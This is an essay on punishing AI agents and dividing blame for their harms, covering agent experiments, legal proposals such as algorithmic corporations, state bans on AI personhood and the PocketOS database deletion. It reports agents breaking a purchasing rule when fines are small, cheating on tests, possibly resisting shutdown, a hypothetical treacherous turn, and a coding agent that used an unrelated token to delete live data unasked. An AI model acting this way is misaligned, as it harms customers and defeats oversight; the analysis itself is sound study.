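*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing agent. A regulation required a certified vendor, but the cheapest one charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified vendor charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it fell from 100% to 34%.

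The fine equaled the $2,400 saved by breaking the rule, so breaking it saved money on average unless an audit was certain. An agent that cares only about cost will comply when the fine multiplied by its probability is more than $2,400, so a $7,200 fine should be enough whenever its probability is above one in three. Yet Gemini complied in only 18% of trials when it was told that a $7,200 fine was likely, though it was also told in the same prompt that the rule was optional.

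The company would have paid these fines, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent avoids penalties on itself. But it suggests that stating a small penalty can lead an agent to treat a prohibited act as something the company can pay to do. Similarly, in a well-known study of daycare centres, parents picked their children up late more often after the centres introduced a fine for it.

Criminologists generally find that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested a similar idea by telling some coding agents that a human auditor would review every change they made to a file. One test in each task contradicted the specification, so the agents could pass every test only by cheating. The warning had no reliable effect across five models. In a follow-up, the researchers added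 one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, and no agent cheated in any of the 280 runs. Some of the agents may have cheated because they were unsure which instruction to follow, and a threat does little to resolve that uncertainty.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) comes closer to testing a penalty on the agent itself. Over ten rounds, four agents chose how much to contribute to a shared pot. In one version, each could pay to penalize the others after seeing their contributions. This option sustains cooperation among people, but it did not increase cooperation among the language models at any size tested. One of the models had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the result may not apply to the leading models.

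A developer could try to give agents more to lose. DeBardeleben warns that an agent that cared strongly about its survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects, and Palisade's shutdown experiments suggest this worry is realistic. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that agents more capable than us may become impossible to disable in practice, and may have motives so different from ours that threats don't deter them.

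Communication requires someone who can take in the message. By withdrawing a model, a developer can show victims that it takes the harm seriously, but that message is about the developer's own standards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers having agents express disapproval to one another. It draws on the example of a hunting band whose members, including those of the lowest status, sanctioned an accomplished hunter called Cephu in their everyday dealings until he rejoined them. The paper says the effect of such signals on an agent's later conduct is unknown and may differ for a subagent that exists for only one task.

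*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a platform could require new agents to read about the punishments of earlier ones. This might backfire, because a list of punished offences can also show agents how to commit them. Vaid's agents cheated more often after seeing a teammate's cheat, even when a reviewer had nearly always rejected it.

The three measures are best at preventing harm. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete backups, for example. But such measures can prevent harm whether or not the model has done anything wrong. As DeBardeleben recounts, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, and Anthropic briefly suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Neither the government nor Anthropic was punishing the models. A developer would have just as good a reason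 to restrict a model that had deleted backups only in tests as one that had harmed a customer, so Tigard's worry about distinguishing wrongdoers from others is serious here.

Retraining seems well suited to reform as a purpose of punishment, and Sparrow himself allows that rehabilitation may not require suffering. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that AI systems can't learn from sanctions. This is true of an instance that has ended, but developers do change models by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour during training.

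Gogoshin (2021) argues in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that blame among adults works largely by discouraging people from repeating what they did. Suppose a man breaks his promise to help a friend move because he wants to see the end of a match. He already knows that promises matter, so his friend's resentment doesn't teach him why he shouldn't have broken it, but it stings, which makes him less likely to do it again. Gogoshin concludes that a robot that reliably follows moral rules could be responsible enough to belong to the moral community, whatever its reasons for following them.

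### Changing a system and giving it a reason to change

Gogoshin may be right about how blame often works, but people also change because they see a reason to. A shoplifter may stop stealing because he now sees what the thefts did to the shopkeeper, or because he is afraid of prison. In both cases he acts on a reason. If a drug removed his urge to steal, it would change him without giving him a reason to stop. Retraining is more like the drug. It adjusts the weights until the unwanted behaviour becomes rare, and it doesn't require the model to accept that the behaviour was wrong.

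People can also give a model a reason by writing it in the prompt. Ozer and Nti did this with a sentence about the specification, and it worked without retraining or threats. But its effect lasts only while it stays in the prompt, whereas retraining carries over to every later run.

Retraining may also teach something narrower than the developer hoped. If the coding agent deletes the backups in 0 of 20 runs after retraining, it may have learned to respect other people's files, or only to stop and ask when a disk fills up. To find out, the developer would have to test it in other situations, such as one where it could cancel another team's job to finish its own.

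Whichever measure the developer chooses, the instance that deleted the backups has probably ended by then.

| Measure | Effect on the instance that acted | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the run | It stops a little earlier than it would have | None; the user can start another |
| Retraining the model | None, if it has already ended | Every later instance behaves differently |
| Removing an agent's permissions | It loses them, if it has stored memory and is still working | Its customer loses part of a service |
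| Withdrawing the version | None, if it has already ended | All users lose the model, and the developer loses income |

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* raises the same problem for criminal law. If the law punishes one instance, the user can open a new chat and commit the crime again, but if it punishes the model, it also punishes "innocent" instances. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses systems in which a new agent inherits its creator's reputation and other agents refuse to deal with it if that reputation is bad, so an offender can't escape by making copies. That could stop a sanctioned operator from starting over with a new agent, but it wouldn't penalize the instance that acted.

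### Danaher's retribution gap

Even if punishing a machine makes no sense, people may still want to punish someone. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, cites experiments in which people pay to punish those who break a group's norms, and others in which people who say they favour deterrence still set penalties by how blameworthy the offender is. Robots will cause more harm as they do more, but they are unlikely to have the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment. Their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. The wish to punish will then have no fitting target, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

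A retributivist could say that there is no gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries about what people will do if their wish to punish goes unsatisfied. They may find scapegoats, or they may lose faith in courts that can find nobody to convict. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at other self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. Danaher also sees an opportunity for those who want the law to be less retributive in general.

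Companies could exploit people's wish to punish. In the experiments that Danaher reviews, people held robots more responsible when they looked human, and less responsible when they explained what they were doing. A manufacturer could therefore design a robot to attract blame that belongs to the manufacturer. A coding agent that writes "I panicked" might also draw blame away from the company that made it, without anyone intending it.

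Tigard treats corporate fines as a precedent for sanctioning something that can't feel remorse. Danaher points out that such fines left people dissatisfied after the 2008 financial crisis, when many wanted individual bankers to suffer and not just their companies to pay. These views are compatible, because a fine can change what a bank does even if the public finds it inadequate.

Fines work on banks for reasons that don't apply to models. A bank has money to lose, it is still the same company next year, and the people who run it can feel the loss and change its policies. A model has no money unless someone gives it some, as several proposals for AI agents would. Withdrawing a model costs its developer income, so this apparent sanction on the model falls mostly on the company, whose managers can respond to it.

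### If models could suffer

Sparrow's main objection would no longer apply if models could suffer, but that alone wouldn't make them accountable. Mice can suffer, and people don't blame them for what they do. A model would also need the regard for others that Shoemaker requires.

It would still be difficult to find a punishment that hurt the right target. Retraining might be painless, and an instance that has ended feels nothing. A developer could load the old transcript into the same model and make the resulting instance suffer. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether that instance would be a new one. If it is new, the developer would be making it suffer for something it only seems to remember doing. The developer could also do this to a thousand copies at once, a case that ordinary ideas of proportionate punishment don't cover.

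The model would also have claims of its own. Alexander and Simon think that an AI person accused of serious harm should be quarantined temporarily and then tried. It should have an agent to represent it and, if security allows, take part in the trial through a virtual environment. The burden of proof would be higher at trial than for precautionary measures, because the punishment might be permanent destruction, disabling or alteration. They leave open whether permanent deletion would violate principles and laws against capital punishment.

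Sparrow saw a paradox in this. Armies want robots so that they can fight without risking soldiers' lives, but a robot that could suffer enough for punishment to make sense would itself be a soldier whose death mattered. A company that uses agents because it can copy, restart and delete them freely would face the same difficulty if those agents could suffer in this way.

Nobody knows whether current models can suffer. A developer who tries to make a sanction hurt may therefore hurt thousands of instances that did nothing wrong, which would be much worse than the effort wasted if the model feels nothing. Taking away the coding agent's permission to delete files protects the customer's backups whether or not the model can suffer, and it doesn't involve trying to hurt the model.

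## Proposals to make AI agents pay for harm

Taking away the coding agent's permission to delete files protects the remaining backups, but the customer has still lost the others and wants compensation. Several recent proposals would make the agent pay from money held in its own name. Their supporters want to compensate victims and give agents a reason to avoid causing harm, and don't claim that the agent deserves the loss.

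A measure can compensate the customer without penalizing the agent, or the reverse. If an insurer pays her for the backups, the agent may lose nothing. If a court fines the agent and the state keeps the money, she gets no compensation.

### Suing the ship

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. It keeps running after its owner dies, and when it harms someone years later, the victim has nobody to sue.

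Maritime law deals with a similar problem. A ship can do serious damage while its owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. A claimant can therefore sue the ship itself, and nobody has to believe that the ship is to blame. Lawyers call this an action *in rem* (against a thing). The court arrests the ship, and if the owner doesn't defend it and pay the claim, the court can order the sale of the ship or its cargo.

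Suing a ship works because the ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, but an AI agent may own nothing, and anyone who has its files can copy it. The paper therefore proposes giving agents something that a court can seize. It borrows from Roman law, under which a slave owner could set up a separate fund, the *peculium*, for an enslaved person to do business with. The owner's liability for that business was limited to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would be registered capital, held in something like an escrow account, or insurance that covers the damage an agent might do.

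Registration could itself be valuable, too. If agents needed a registered title to trade, a court could revoke the title of an agent that had caused harm, and the companies that supply models could refuse to run that agent.

The Roman fund gave creditors assets to claim, but it also capped what the owner had to pay. If the required capital is too small, a similar fund for an AI agent will protect the owner better than the victim.

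### How much an agent must have to lose

A penalty deters an agent that weighs costs and benefits only if the expected loss is greater than the gain. If p is the chance of detection, L the loss if the agent is caught and G the gain from breaking the rule, the condition is:

p × L > G

Suppose an agent can gain $10,000 by breaking a rule and has a 20% chance of being caught. To deter it, the fine must exceed $50,000 ($10,000 ÷ 0.2). If the agent holds only $5,000, its expected loss is $1,000, so breaking the rule still leaves it $9,000 ahead on average. Raising the fine to a million dollars makes no difference, because the agent can't lose more than it has.

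A court would normally take back the gain too, and it might revoke the agent's registration. The table adds these losses one at a time, assuming the registration would have brought in another $60,000.

| What the agent loses if caught | Total loss | Expected loss at 20% | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its $5,000 fund | $5,000 | $1,000 | No |
| The fund and the $10,000 gain | $15,000 | $3,000 | No |
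| The fund, the gain and its registration | $75,000 | $15,000 | Yes |

An agent with little cash can still have a lot to lose if it has a valuable future. An agent about to finish its only job has no such future, so revoking its registration next month won't deter it. Better detection would also help, but if the agent could lose only the fund and the gain, the chance of detection would have to exceed two in three to deter it.

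The amount needed to compensate a victim differs from the amount needed to deter the agent. If the customer's backups were worth $40,000, the agent's $5,000 fund leaves her $35,000 short, even if losing it would deter the agent. Insurance could cover the difference, but then the agent loses only the increase in its premiums, or its coverage if the insurer drops it.

The calculation also assumes that the agent cares about money. If the coding agent's only goal is to finish tonight's job, a bill that arrives next week doesn't affect that goal.

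### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The law would recognise the company but not the individual AIs inside it.

An A-corp would act through digital signatures, whereas an ordinary company acts through identifiable people such as its directors. The A-corp's AI managers would hold a private key, a secret code they use to sign payments and contracts. Anyone could check a signature against the matching public key in a national registry without learning the private key. The registry would also record the human owners so that investigators could find them, but a shop dealing with the company wouldn't need to know who they are.

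The managers can issue tokens that give other agents narrower powers. In the home-network story, the lead Claude might let one copy inspect the network settings but not change them, and let another spend up to $100. The Qwen agents could look at nearby routers and take notes. A supplier would only have to check whether a token covered the request, not whether two copies were the same agent. If a purchase looked suspicious, investigators could trace its token back to the key, the company and the owner. The A-corp couldn't defend itself by saying that a junior agent had gone beyond its job, as an employer sometimes can.

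This works well for acts that somebody checks. A bank can refuse an unsigned payment, but an access point that accepts a default password doesn't check for a token, so an agent that intends to break in has good reason not to show one. Arbel and colleagues recognise a related problem with accidents, since a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check anything. They think the law should eventually require agents to act in public only through A-corps, and businesses to verify the agents' credentials. Under such rules, an agent that broke in without a token might still have left a trail when it bought its computing power.

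### Why its authors expect stable agents

Arbel and colleagues also intend the A-corp to supply thick identity, a lasting unit with coherent goals that the law can aim at. They expect this unit to emerge because the agents will need the company's money, and don't propose to find it by examining the agents.

An AI agent needs resources for almost any goal and can't run at all without computing power, so the agent with the key has to be careful about sharing it. If it gives full powers to an agent with different goals, that agent can legally spend everything, and the first agent can't go to court because the law doesn't recognise it. Suppose one Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul, and another, which wants to book one to Copenhagen, asks to help run the company. The first could let the second compare car services to the airport, then give it more authority if it proves reliable. Full control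 should end up with agents that share the same goals, much as founders look for cofounders who share their vision.

Some agents will misjudge one another. Two managers with competing goals will then each rush to spend the company's money before the other does, and the company will run out of computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to be those whose managers share the same goals.

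Nobody has yet tested this prediction on a real market of A-corps. It also explains why A-corps would be coherent better than it explains why they would behave well. Competition favours companies that keep their money, and these will be law-abiding only if breaking the law usually costs more than it brings in. An A-corp that repeatedly got away with fraud would survive too, and its managers might agree with one another perfectly.

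The human owner of an A-corp could take the profits as dividends and close the company, so its agents might never have much to lose. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let the agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. That would give the agents something to protect, but I suspect many owners would rather use agents they don't have to pay.

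### Copies and owners

A sanctioned agent could copy itself and register under a new name. People do something similar when they abandon a company with debts and carry on the business through a new one, called a phoenix company. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* notes that humans find it hard to escape their past because they can't easily change their bodies or relationships, and proposes that registries create similar obstacles for agents. A registry could record which agent created which, put a sanctioned operator's new agents on probation, and require each new agent to put up its own money.

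Under the A-corp scheme, a copy of an AI agent starts with nothing. The original has to give it a share of the company's assets, which leaves less for the original. A copy that leaves the company is "unbanked", and sellers of computing power would have little reason to sell to it because they would have no legal protection if it failed to pay.

That is a good answer if nearly every seller checks. It is weaker if the copy runs on a computer its user already owns, or deals with people who would rather not know who it is. Arbel and colleagues expect some sellers to prefer ignorance, and they consider making businesses that fail to check jointly liable for the harm as one possible penalty.

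Owners could also use an A-corp to avoid paying for harm. Someone might put $5,000 into one, collect the profits for years and let it go bankrupt when it harms somebody. Arbel and colleagues still favour limited liability, under which owners can normally lose no more than their stake. They think it will encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent would not deter anyone. Owners who ordered the wrongdoing would remain personally liable. Courts could also "pierce the veil" and make an owner pay from their own assets if the company had too little capital or the owner had mixed its money with their own. If this proves too lenient, Arbel and colleagues are open to making owners fully liable.

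Veil piercing happens only after the harm, when the owner may be abroad or have spent the money. Capital or insurance registered in advance would still be available, so an A-corp seems to need something like the digital peculium as well. Requiring enough of either would make agents more expensive to run, which weakens the hope that people will adopt A-corps by choice.

### Agents that don't respond, or respond too well

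Arbel and colleagues expect penalties to work even on agents that feel no fear or pain. They have built an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives, and they invite sceptics to try it.

Models do react to costs in a prompt, but not always as the calculation predicts. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash usually broke a rule that the prompt called optional, even when the company's likely fine was three times the saving. An agent that handles a company's money badly in a simple purchase is poorly suited to managing money of its own.

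A different agent might respond to incentives extremely well. It could obey the law for years while gathering money and influence, then break it once nobody could stop it. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. In the formula, the gain is then enormous and the chance of a penalty is close to zero. Arbel and colleagues argue that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that A-corps would keep those resources where courts can see and confiscate them. They add that agents with a legal way to prosper have less reason to rebel, and that other A-corps would want to protect the system they profit from. These safeguards make a treacherous turn less attractive, but they don't help much against an agent that has already moved its resources beyond the courts' reach.

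Deterrence also conflicts with keeping people in control of the economy. A court can deter an agent from a large crime only if the agent owns a lot, and agents that own a lot have a lot of power. Arbel and colleagues counter that the returns from automation might otherwise go to the few companies that build the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, ban them from critical sectors, or let them grow only if they have a good record. Alexander and Simon point out that the state can dissolve any corporation it creates, so it already has the legal power to shut down one run by an AI.

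That is an advantage over giving an AI the rights of a natural person, whose personhood a state can't revoke. But dissolving a company doesn't by itself stop its software, and a government may hesitate to dissolve one that runs a port or a payment system.

### Legal duties without personhood

An AI agent could also have legal duties without owning anything. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making AI agents "legal actors". The law would attribute actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it, but wouldn't have to give it any rights. The law already does roughly the reverse for young children, who have rights but fewer duties than adults. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the main historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and they reject it as a model.

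O'Keefe and colleagues think that capable AI agents can read the law and change what they do, which makes them like a knife that could tell when someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its own blade. We don't blame an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but it would be reasonable to require this one to retract its blade.

An A-corp obeys the law when breaking it would cost too much, whereas a law-following agent would obey even if its user ordered otherwise, because its developer had given it a strong motivation to do so. This could help most in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. Many legal duties depend on intent, which some critics doubt AI agents have. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that intention can be understood largely by its function, as a plan or disposition to bring something about. This is close to List's view of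 agency.

They insist that an agent's duties wouldn't excuse the people behind it, who would have to make sure it followed the law. The category may also be less novel than it sounds. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent in Spanish law for legal actors that lack full personhood. But giving an agent a legal duty doesn't give it money to pay damages. If the coding agent broke such a duty when it deleted the backups, the customer would still need a person, a company or a fund to claim against.

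### States that deny AI personhood

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine US state legislatures that have introduced or passed bills denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. It lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but the legislation tracker FastDemocracy shows that the bill became law in April 2026, two months before the article came out.

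| State | What the measure does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah | Deny AI legal personhood | Enacted in 2022, 2023 and 2024; a challenge to Utah's law was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law | Became law in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma (HB 3546) | Denies AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; not enacted |
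| Ohio (HB 469) | Declares AI nonsentient and denies it personhood, property and liability | Still in a House committee in April 2026 |
| Missouri (HB 2286) | Bars government bodies from recognising personhood in AI, rivers, animals and weather, among other things | Introduced; pending in June 2026 |

The sponsors mainly worry that companies will blame their software. The Ohio bill is meant to outlaw the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it", according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The Regulatory Review reports that Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies shifting "accidents onto the AI". In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) quoted him as looking for ways to revive some of his ideas about AI.

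These measures differ in how much they would block. Tennessee's law excludes machines from its new definition of a person, but in an A-corp the person is the company, so the law seems to leave room for a company that humans own and AI agents run. Arbel and colleagues cite Tennessee, along with Wyoming, as a state that already recognises organisations governed by an algorithm. The definition would be more of an obstacle to O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, because existing duties that apply to a "person" wouldn't apply to an AI agent unless the legislature extended them.

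Ohio's H.B. 469 would bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). The bill would rule out A-corps because they need AI managers, even though the company itself would own the property and be the defendant in any lawsuit.

The Regulatory Review criticizes the laws for settling a scientific question permanently, since none of them has an expiry date or requires a later review. It suggests that Oklahoma could have made its ban lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. An expiry date would answer an objection about consciousness, but the case for making agents pay does not depend on consciousness. A legislature could change its mind about A-corps simply because too many victims were going without compensation.

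Denying personhood keeps the focus on people and companies, as the sponsors want, but it offers less to the victim of the agent whose owner has died. A state could still let courts seize that agent's servers or money as property. O'Keefe and colleagues regard lawsuits against ships as really about the rights of the people with an interest in the ship. On that view, a court can sell the ship without treating it as a person.

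## Dividing blame among developers, deployers and users

If the law won't treat an AI agent as a person, anyone it harms has to seek redress from the people and companies behind it. Some philosophers have argued that when a machine causes certain harms, no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. They call this a responsibility gap.

### The gap as Matthias and Sparrow describe it

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary product, the instructions pass control from the maker to the user. If you burn down your house with a candle that works normally, you are responsible, because everyone knows what a lit candle does. If it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects that of a candle.

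A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer wrote a sound learning program, but the lift has since changed its own settings in response to traffic the manufacturer never saw. The lift also learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer for a delay it could neither predict nor prevent.

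Sparrow argues similarly about the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. If the programmers warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. If the system learns from experience and makes its own choices, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Commanding officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target, but a shell doesn't choose where to land, and Sparrow thinks it eventually becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for choices the machine made. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

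On both arguments, blame requires a lot of foresight. Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can predict statistically how its lifts will behave, and rejects it because a statistic guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But we often blame people for harms they could predict only statistically. A driver who reads his phone doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, and we still blame him if he does.

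How much a party can foresee also depends on how many tasks it oversees. Suppose that in one task out of 100,000, a coding agent makes a destructive deletion that nobody asked for. A developer whose model does a million such tasks a day should expect about ten of these deletions daily. A customer who gives the agent 5,000 tasks a year has only about a 5% chance of suffering one in that time. Neither can predict when a deletion will happen, but the developer can be practically certain that some customer will suffer one.

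Sparrow also assumes that if an act is fully the machine's own, nobody else can be responsible for it. We don't treat people this way. A nightclub owner who hires a doorman with a record of assaults is partly to blame when the doorman breaks a customer's arm, even though the doorman had his own reasons. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders don't fully control them, and thinks this makes it hard to say who is responsible for a particular killing. But few people would think a commander is less responsible because he sent children instead of adults.

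### Replies to the gap

The simplest reply is that somebody was careless in building, releasing or using the machine. Sparrow would blame negligent programmers, and Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning buyers of the dangers. This reply works when someone should have expected that kind of harm and could have made it less likely with reasonable precautions. It covers more cases now than it did in 2004, because a developer can test a language model on thousands of simulated tasks before release, and the weights usually stay fixed while customers use it.

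What counts as careless changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released an experimental worm (a program that copies itself) that spread much faster than he expected. Worms were so new that it was debatable whether he had been negligent, but their novelty would no longer be a reasonable excuse today. The negligence reply can't cover harm that occurs despite everyone taking reasonable care, though.

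For those cases, Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone accept responsibility in advance. A person would take on a socially prestigious office and, in return, agree to answer for whatever the machine does. Victims would then have someone to hold responsible. The arrangement also partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the office-holder consented to the role and benefits from it.

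However, agreeing to take responsibility for harm doesn't make someone at fault for it. A minister who resigns over an official's mistake takes responsibility for it without having made it. Maximilian Kiener argues that people can owe an explanation for harm that wasn't their fault. The proposal therefore works better for deciding who must explain and make amends than for deciding who deserves resentment. It also works only for people who had a real choice. A junior programmer whose employer makes her use a coding agent gains no prestige from it, and someone who clicks "accept" under twenty pages of terms has hardly made a considered promise.

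A responsibility gap may also not be a bad thing. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Peter Königs, 2022) argues that neither the feared consequences nor the rules of just war give us good reason to worry about one. In one of Matthias's own examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Likewise, if an agent deletes some backups despite everyone's care, and an insurer pays for them, insisting on blaming someone would only produce a scapegoat.

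This reply is much weaker when someone benefits from having nobody to blame. Nobody profits from a sandstorm, but a company can save money by skipping tests and then say it didn't know what its model might do.

### Questions for each party

These replies suggest what an investigator should ask about the developer, the deployer and the user:

- What could it foresee? It is enough to have foreseen the kind of harm, without the date or the victim.
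- What could it have prevented, and how much would that have cost?
- What did it promise, and did others rely on the promise?
- What did it gain from taking the risk?

A company that profits from a risk to other people owes them more effort to reduce it, and it can't easily argue that they should bear the loss. This is true even though profiting from something doesn't in itself make anyone blameworthy.

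Several parties usually contribute to an accident, which makes it hard to assign blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing might have been harmless without the others.

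Sharing blame among several people doesn't make each person's share small, because blame, unlike compensation for a loss, has no fixed total to divide. If two night guards both fall asleep, one guard's lapse doesn't halve the other's blame.

### Whether the model's character excuses its developer

Suppose reruns show that a model version typically deletes whatever gets in its way. Its developer can't excuse this by saying that it's the model's character, just as a kennel that breeds and trains guard dogs can't excuse a bite by saying that the dog is vicious. It can be right both to call the model reckless and to blame the developer for releasing it, because the two judgments are about different parties.

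A settled disposition is also easier to discover than a rare slip. If the model deletes the backups in 80% of runs, a developer who tests that situation three times has less than a 1% chance of missing it (0.2³ = 0.008). If the model does it once in a thousand runs, a developer who tests fifty times will still miss it about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). Evidence that an act was out of character therefore helps the developer's defence, while evidence that it was in character usually counts against a developer who could have been expected to test that kind of situation.

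There are exceptions. A customer may have created the disposition by fine-tuning the model, as Betley and colleagues did with 6,000 examples, or the agent may have picked it up from its own stored notes. If the developer disclosed the disposition, a deployer who went ahead anyway takes on much of the blame, but only if the deployer could understand the warning and act on it.

### The PocketOS deletion

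On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a company called Railway hosted the database. Anthropic is the developer, Cursor the deployer and PocketOS the user, while Railway is none of the three. These labels are little help in dividing blame, and not everyone applies them the same way. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as a deployer.

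Most of the story comes from Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion command. Crane says nobody had asked it to do any of this. The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up their cars.

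Railway's reply came from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The table compares the two accounts.

| Point | Crane's account | Railway's account and other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion | One command deleted the live volume | Railway agrees |
| Safeguards | Railway asked for no confirmation | Railway agrees that the command took effect at once and that users couldn't undo it |
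| The token | Every Railway token had full powers | Railway lists narrower kinds, but admits that its process made the broadest one the easiest to get |
| The backups | They went with the volume, leaving a copy three months old | Railway also kept copies elsewhere, and it restored the data |
| The agent's task | Routine work in staging | Railway says only that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it was trying to fix something unrelated |
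| Cursor's safety features | Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands | Crane is the only source for this |

Crane described the loss before Railway had recovered any data, so his description is out of date. By 27 April, Railway's chief executive had told him that the company had the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. PocketOS and the rental firms still had several days of disruption and emergency work.

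The evidence against Railway is the strongest, because the company has admitted most of it. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, so it knew that people delete things by mistake. On 1 May, a week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for commands sent by software, which suggests the fix took fairly little work. Railway also stood to gain from agents. Crane says that the day before the deletion, the company had promoted a new way of connecting them to its service.

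Railway can say in its defence that customers' automated scripts had long relied on it to carry out commands immediately. That is a reason to offer immediate deletion to customers who want it, but not to make it the only option. Railway may also have had a more specific warning. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, complained that Railway's own agent had deleted a database when asked to look into a connection error. The complaint is unverified and may have come after the PocketOS deletion.

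PocketOS has a reasonable excuse for storing the token. Crane says he created it to manage web addresses and would never have stored it if he had known it could delete live data, and Railway concedes that its process didn't make the choice of token clear. The backups are harder to excuse. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, although Crane says the warning was easy to miss. He also says some of his customers can't operate without PocketOS, so it should have kept a recent copy of its data with another company. The Replit deletion nine months earlier had already shown that a coding agent could delete a company's data. The rental firms gained little or nothing from PocketOS's use of an agent, and they can fairly blame PocketOS even though it was a victim too.

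Cursor may have broken a promise to its users, since Crane quotes its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which would damage live systems. He also says that a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent ignored an instruction not to run anything. But these guardrails may depend on the user's settings, and Crane doesn't say whether his agent needed approval before running commands. Cursor is seriously at fault if approval was required and the check failed, but much of that blame moves to Crane if he had switched approval off.

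Anthropic's share is the hardest to judge. Crane put off the question of the model's responsibility and quoted no promise from Anthropic about deletions. Anthropic hadn't replied to a request for comment when Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* appeared. Anthropic earned money from the model's use and could have trained the model to ask before deleting anything. Replit's agent had also run on Claude models, so the general danger was foreseeable. But without reruns, one deletion isn't enough to tell whether Opus 4.6 tended to delete things without asking.

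Later incidents make ignorance a worse excuse for developers, deployers and users alike. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September. Any developer releasing a coding agent now should expect some deletions like these, though the September incident can't show what Anthropic should have known in April.

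Any of the four companies could probably have prevented the deletion or made it much less harmful. Each can therefore truthfully say that the others should have stopped it, but if that excused one of them, it would excuse all four.

### What the agent's confession changes

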